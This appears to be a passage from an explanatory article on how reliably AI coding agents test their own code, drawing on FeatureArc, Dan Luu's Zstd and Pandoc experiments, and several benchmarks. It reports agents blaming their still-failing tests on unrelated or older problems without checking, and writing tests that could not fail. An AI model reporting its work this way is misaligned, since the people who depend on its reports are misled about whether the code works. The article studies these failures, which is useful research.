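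In one of the failures, the generated test was correct but incomplete. The web framework Django displayed Chinese characters as codes on two kinds of page, an editable form and a read-only display. The test checked only the form, so the agent repaired the form and stopped when the test passed. Guo and colleagues therefore built an agent that writes a separate test for each requirement in the bug report and records what happens when the tests run. On SWE-bench Pro it solved 59.4% of the tasks on average, eight to nine percentage points more than two simpler agents. Both the additional tests and the records contributed to the gain.

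The most direct question is how often an agent's code is right when its own tests pass. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten coding agents built 73 software features in stages, with each stage extending the agent's earlier code. Hidden tests graded every stage, and the agents never saw the results.

In 73.8% of the stages, the agent's last test run passed. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. It follows that the agent's last test run passed in about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and 70% of those that failed them. A passing run was therefore very weak evidence that the code was correct.

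The tests were least reliable when an earlier stage had gone wrong. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of the stages with passing self-tests were correct, and in 95% of cases the agent never noticed the earlier mistake. The agent also ended 367 stages with a self-test still failing. In 321 of them it blamed an unrelated or older problem, but it had run the test on the starting code to check in only 23 of those 321.

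To check whether the hidden tests were wrong, one of the researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every requirement and passed its own tests but failed the hidden ones. In 46, the specifications stated or implied the result the hidden test expected, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code. Across all 239 such stages, *FeatureArc* attributes 54% of the failures to faulty logic or a misread specification and 24% to a missed case or unfinished work, so testing every requirement is not enough if the agent has misunderstood one.

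### Dan Luu's experiments

If agents test badly by default, a user might tell them to use a better method. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, the programmer Dan Luu tried this in 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents had to implement Zstd, a data compression format, from its published standard. Luu compared 26 instructions, such as "Use property-based testing", and four longer testing guides. Luu ran each one 80 times at each of two reasoning settings and counted a run as a success only if the program passed every hidden test.

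Giving agents no testing instructions worked better than most alternatives. Telling them to use the standard Rust test framework doubled the number of tests at the lower setting but didn't produce more correct programs. Test-driven development, which means writing tests before the code, also doubled the number of tests and gave below-average results. When agents made mistakes, they had often failed to test the relevant behaviour or had written the wrong expected result.

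Some tests looked relevant but could not fail. Zstd writes certain bits in one order and reads them back in the other, which is easy to get wrong. Luu describes an agent that recognised the risk, derived the right answer separately and reviewed its code. It then tested a sequence that reads the same in both directions, so its faulty program passed. Other agents tested a feature that handles four streams of data, but they made all four streams identical, which would hide any mix-up between them. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports a related weakness in which agents test what a function should do but rarely what it should leave unchanged.

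The instruction to use differential testing, which means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs, came third from last. Of the 160 agents that received it, 135 did something that resembled it, but none wrote two complete programs. Where the comparison might have caught a bug, they usually wrote the same code twice, with the same bug in both copies. Similarly, audits often repeated the original misunderstanding, even though 151 of the 160 agents told to audit their finished code said they had found something and changed it. The 42 that used a separate agent for the audit did worse than the others, possibly because they were already having more trouble.

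A newer model made a much larger difference than any instruction. These are the averages that Luu, in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, reports for the same task:

| Model and reasoning setting | Programs that passed every hidden test | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 63% | $3.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77% | $5.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | Over 99% | $1 |

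Astra also used the testing methods better. When told to try random inputs, Sol mostly produced invalid data that the program rejected at once, while Astra generated structured data that reached deeper code and exposed real bugs. Nearly all of Astra's programs were correct anyway, so we can't tell from the Zstd task whether the better tests helped. A score of over 99% also doesn't mean that the programs have no bugs, because Luu designed the hidden tests around cases that follow easily from the standard and left out rare ones.

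Luu therefore gave Astra a harder task, reimplementing the document converter Pandoc. None of the instructions led to a fully correct program, but this time many of them gave better results than leaving the instruction out. Test-driven development again did worse. Luu ran each instruction only 25 times, which still cost about $90,000 in total, and warns against reading much into the ranking. The comparison does suggest that advice about testing is more useful to a model that can carry it out.

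### Making the check more independent

Writing the tests from the specification, in a session without access to the code, removes one source of errors shared by the code and the tests. Models also detected more faults this way in experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues. Luu's poor results for test-driven development don't contradict this, because one agent wrote both the tests and the code in the same session. But a separate session can't settle an ambiguous rule, so someone at the shop still has to decide whether a used voucher should work on a later order.

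Using a model from another family helps with misreadings that only one model makes. Nogueira and colleagues found that the choice of models affected the benefit of voting much more than the programming language or the prompt did. Even so, mixed groups achieved less than half of the possible gain, and models from several companies produced some of the same bugs in the launch programs. A second model may also be weaker than the first and add wrong tests of its own.

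Differential testing doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance. If two programs disagree about a voucher, at least one is wrong, and a person can look at that case. But the comparison misses the mistake if both programs misread the rule in the same way. Luu's results with Sol suggest that asking one agent for two versions isn't enough. A team would have to start separate agents, preferably with different models, and pay for a second program that it may never use.

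Hiding the tests from an agent prevents it from fitting its code to the exact cases, but also deprives it of useful information. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared agents that could see the tests from earlier requests with agents that could not. Seeing the tests raised the scores of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 by four to five percentage points, partly because it helped them keep existing features working and partly because it revealed names that later tests used.

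Even hidden tests can reject correct patches, as Aggarwal and Hu found, or check too little. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), 644 patches passed the tests for the reported problem, but 221 (34%) failed a second set of tests for further constraints on the repair.

A team can give the agent some examples and hold back others for the final check. A shop might show the agent how a voucher reduces one order, but hold back the case where a used voucher is applied to a new order. If the agent's program fails that case and the shop tells the agent why, the case is no longer hidden, so the shop needs a new one for the next version.
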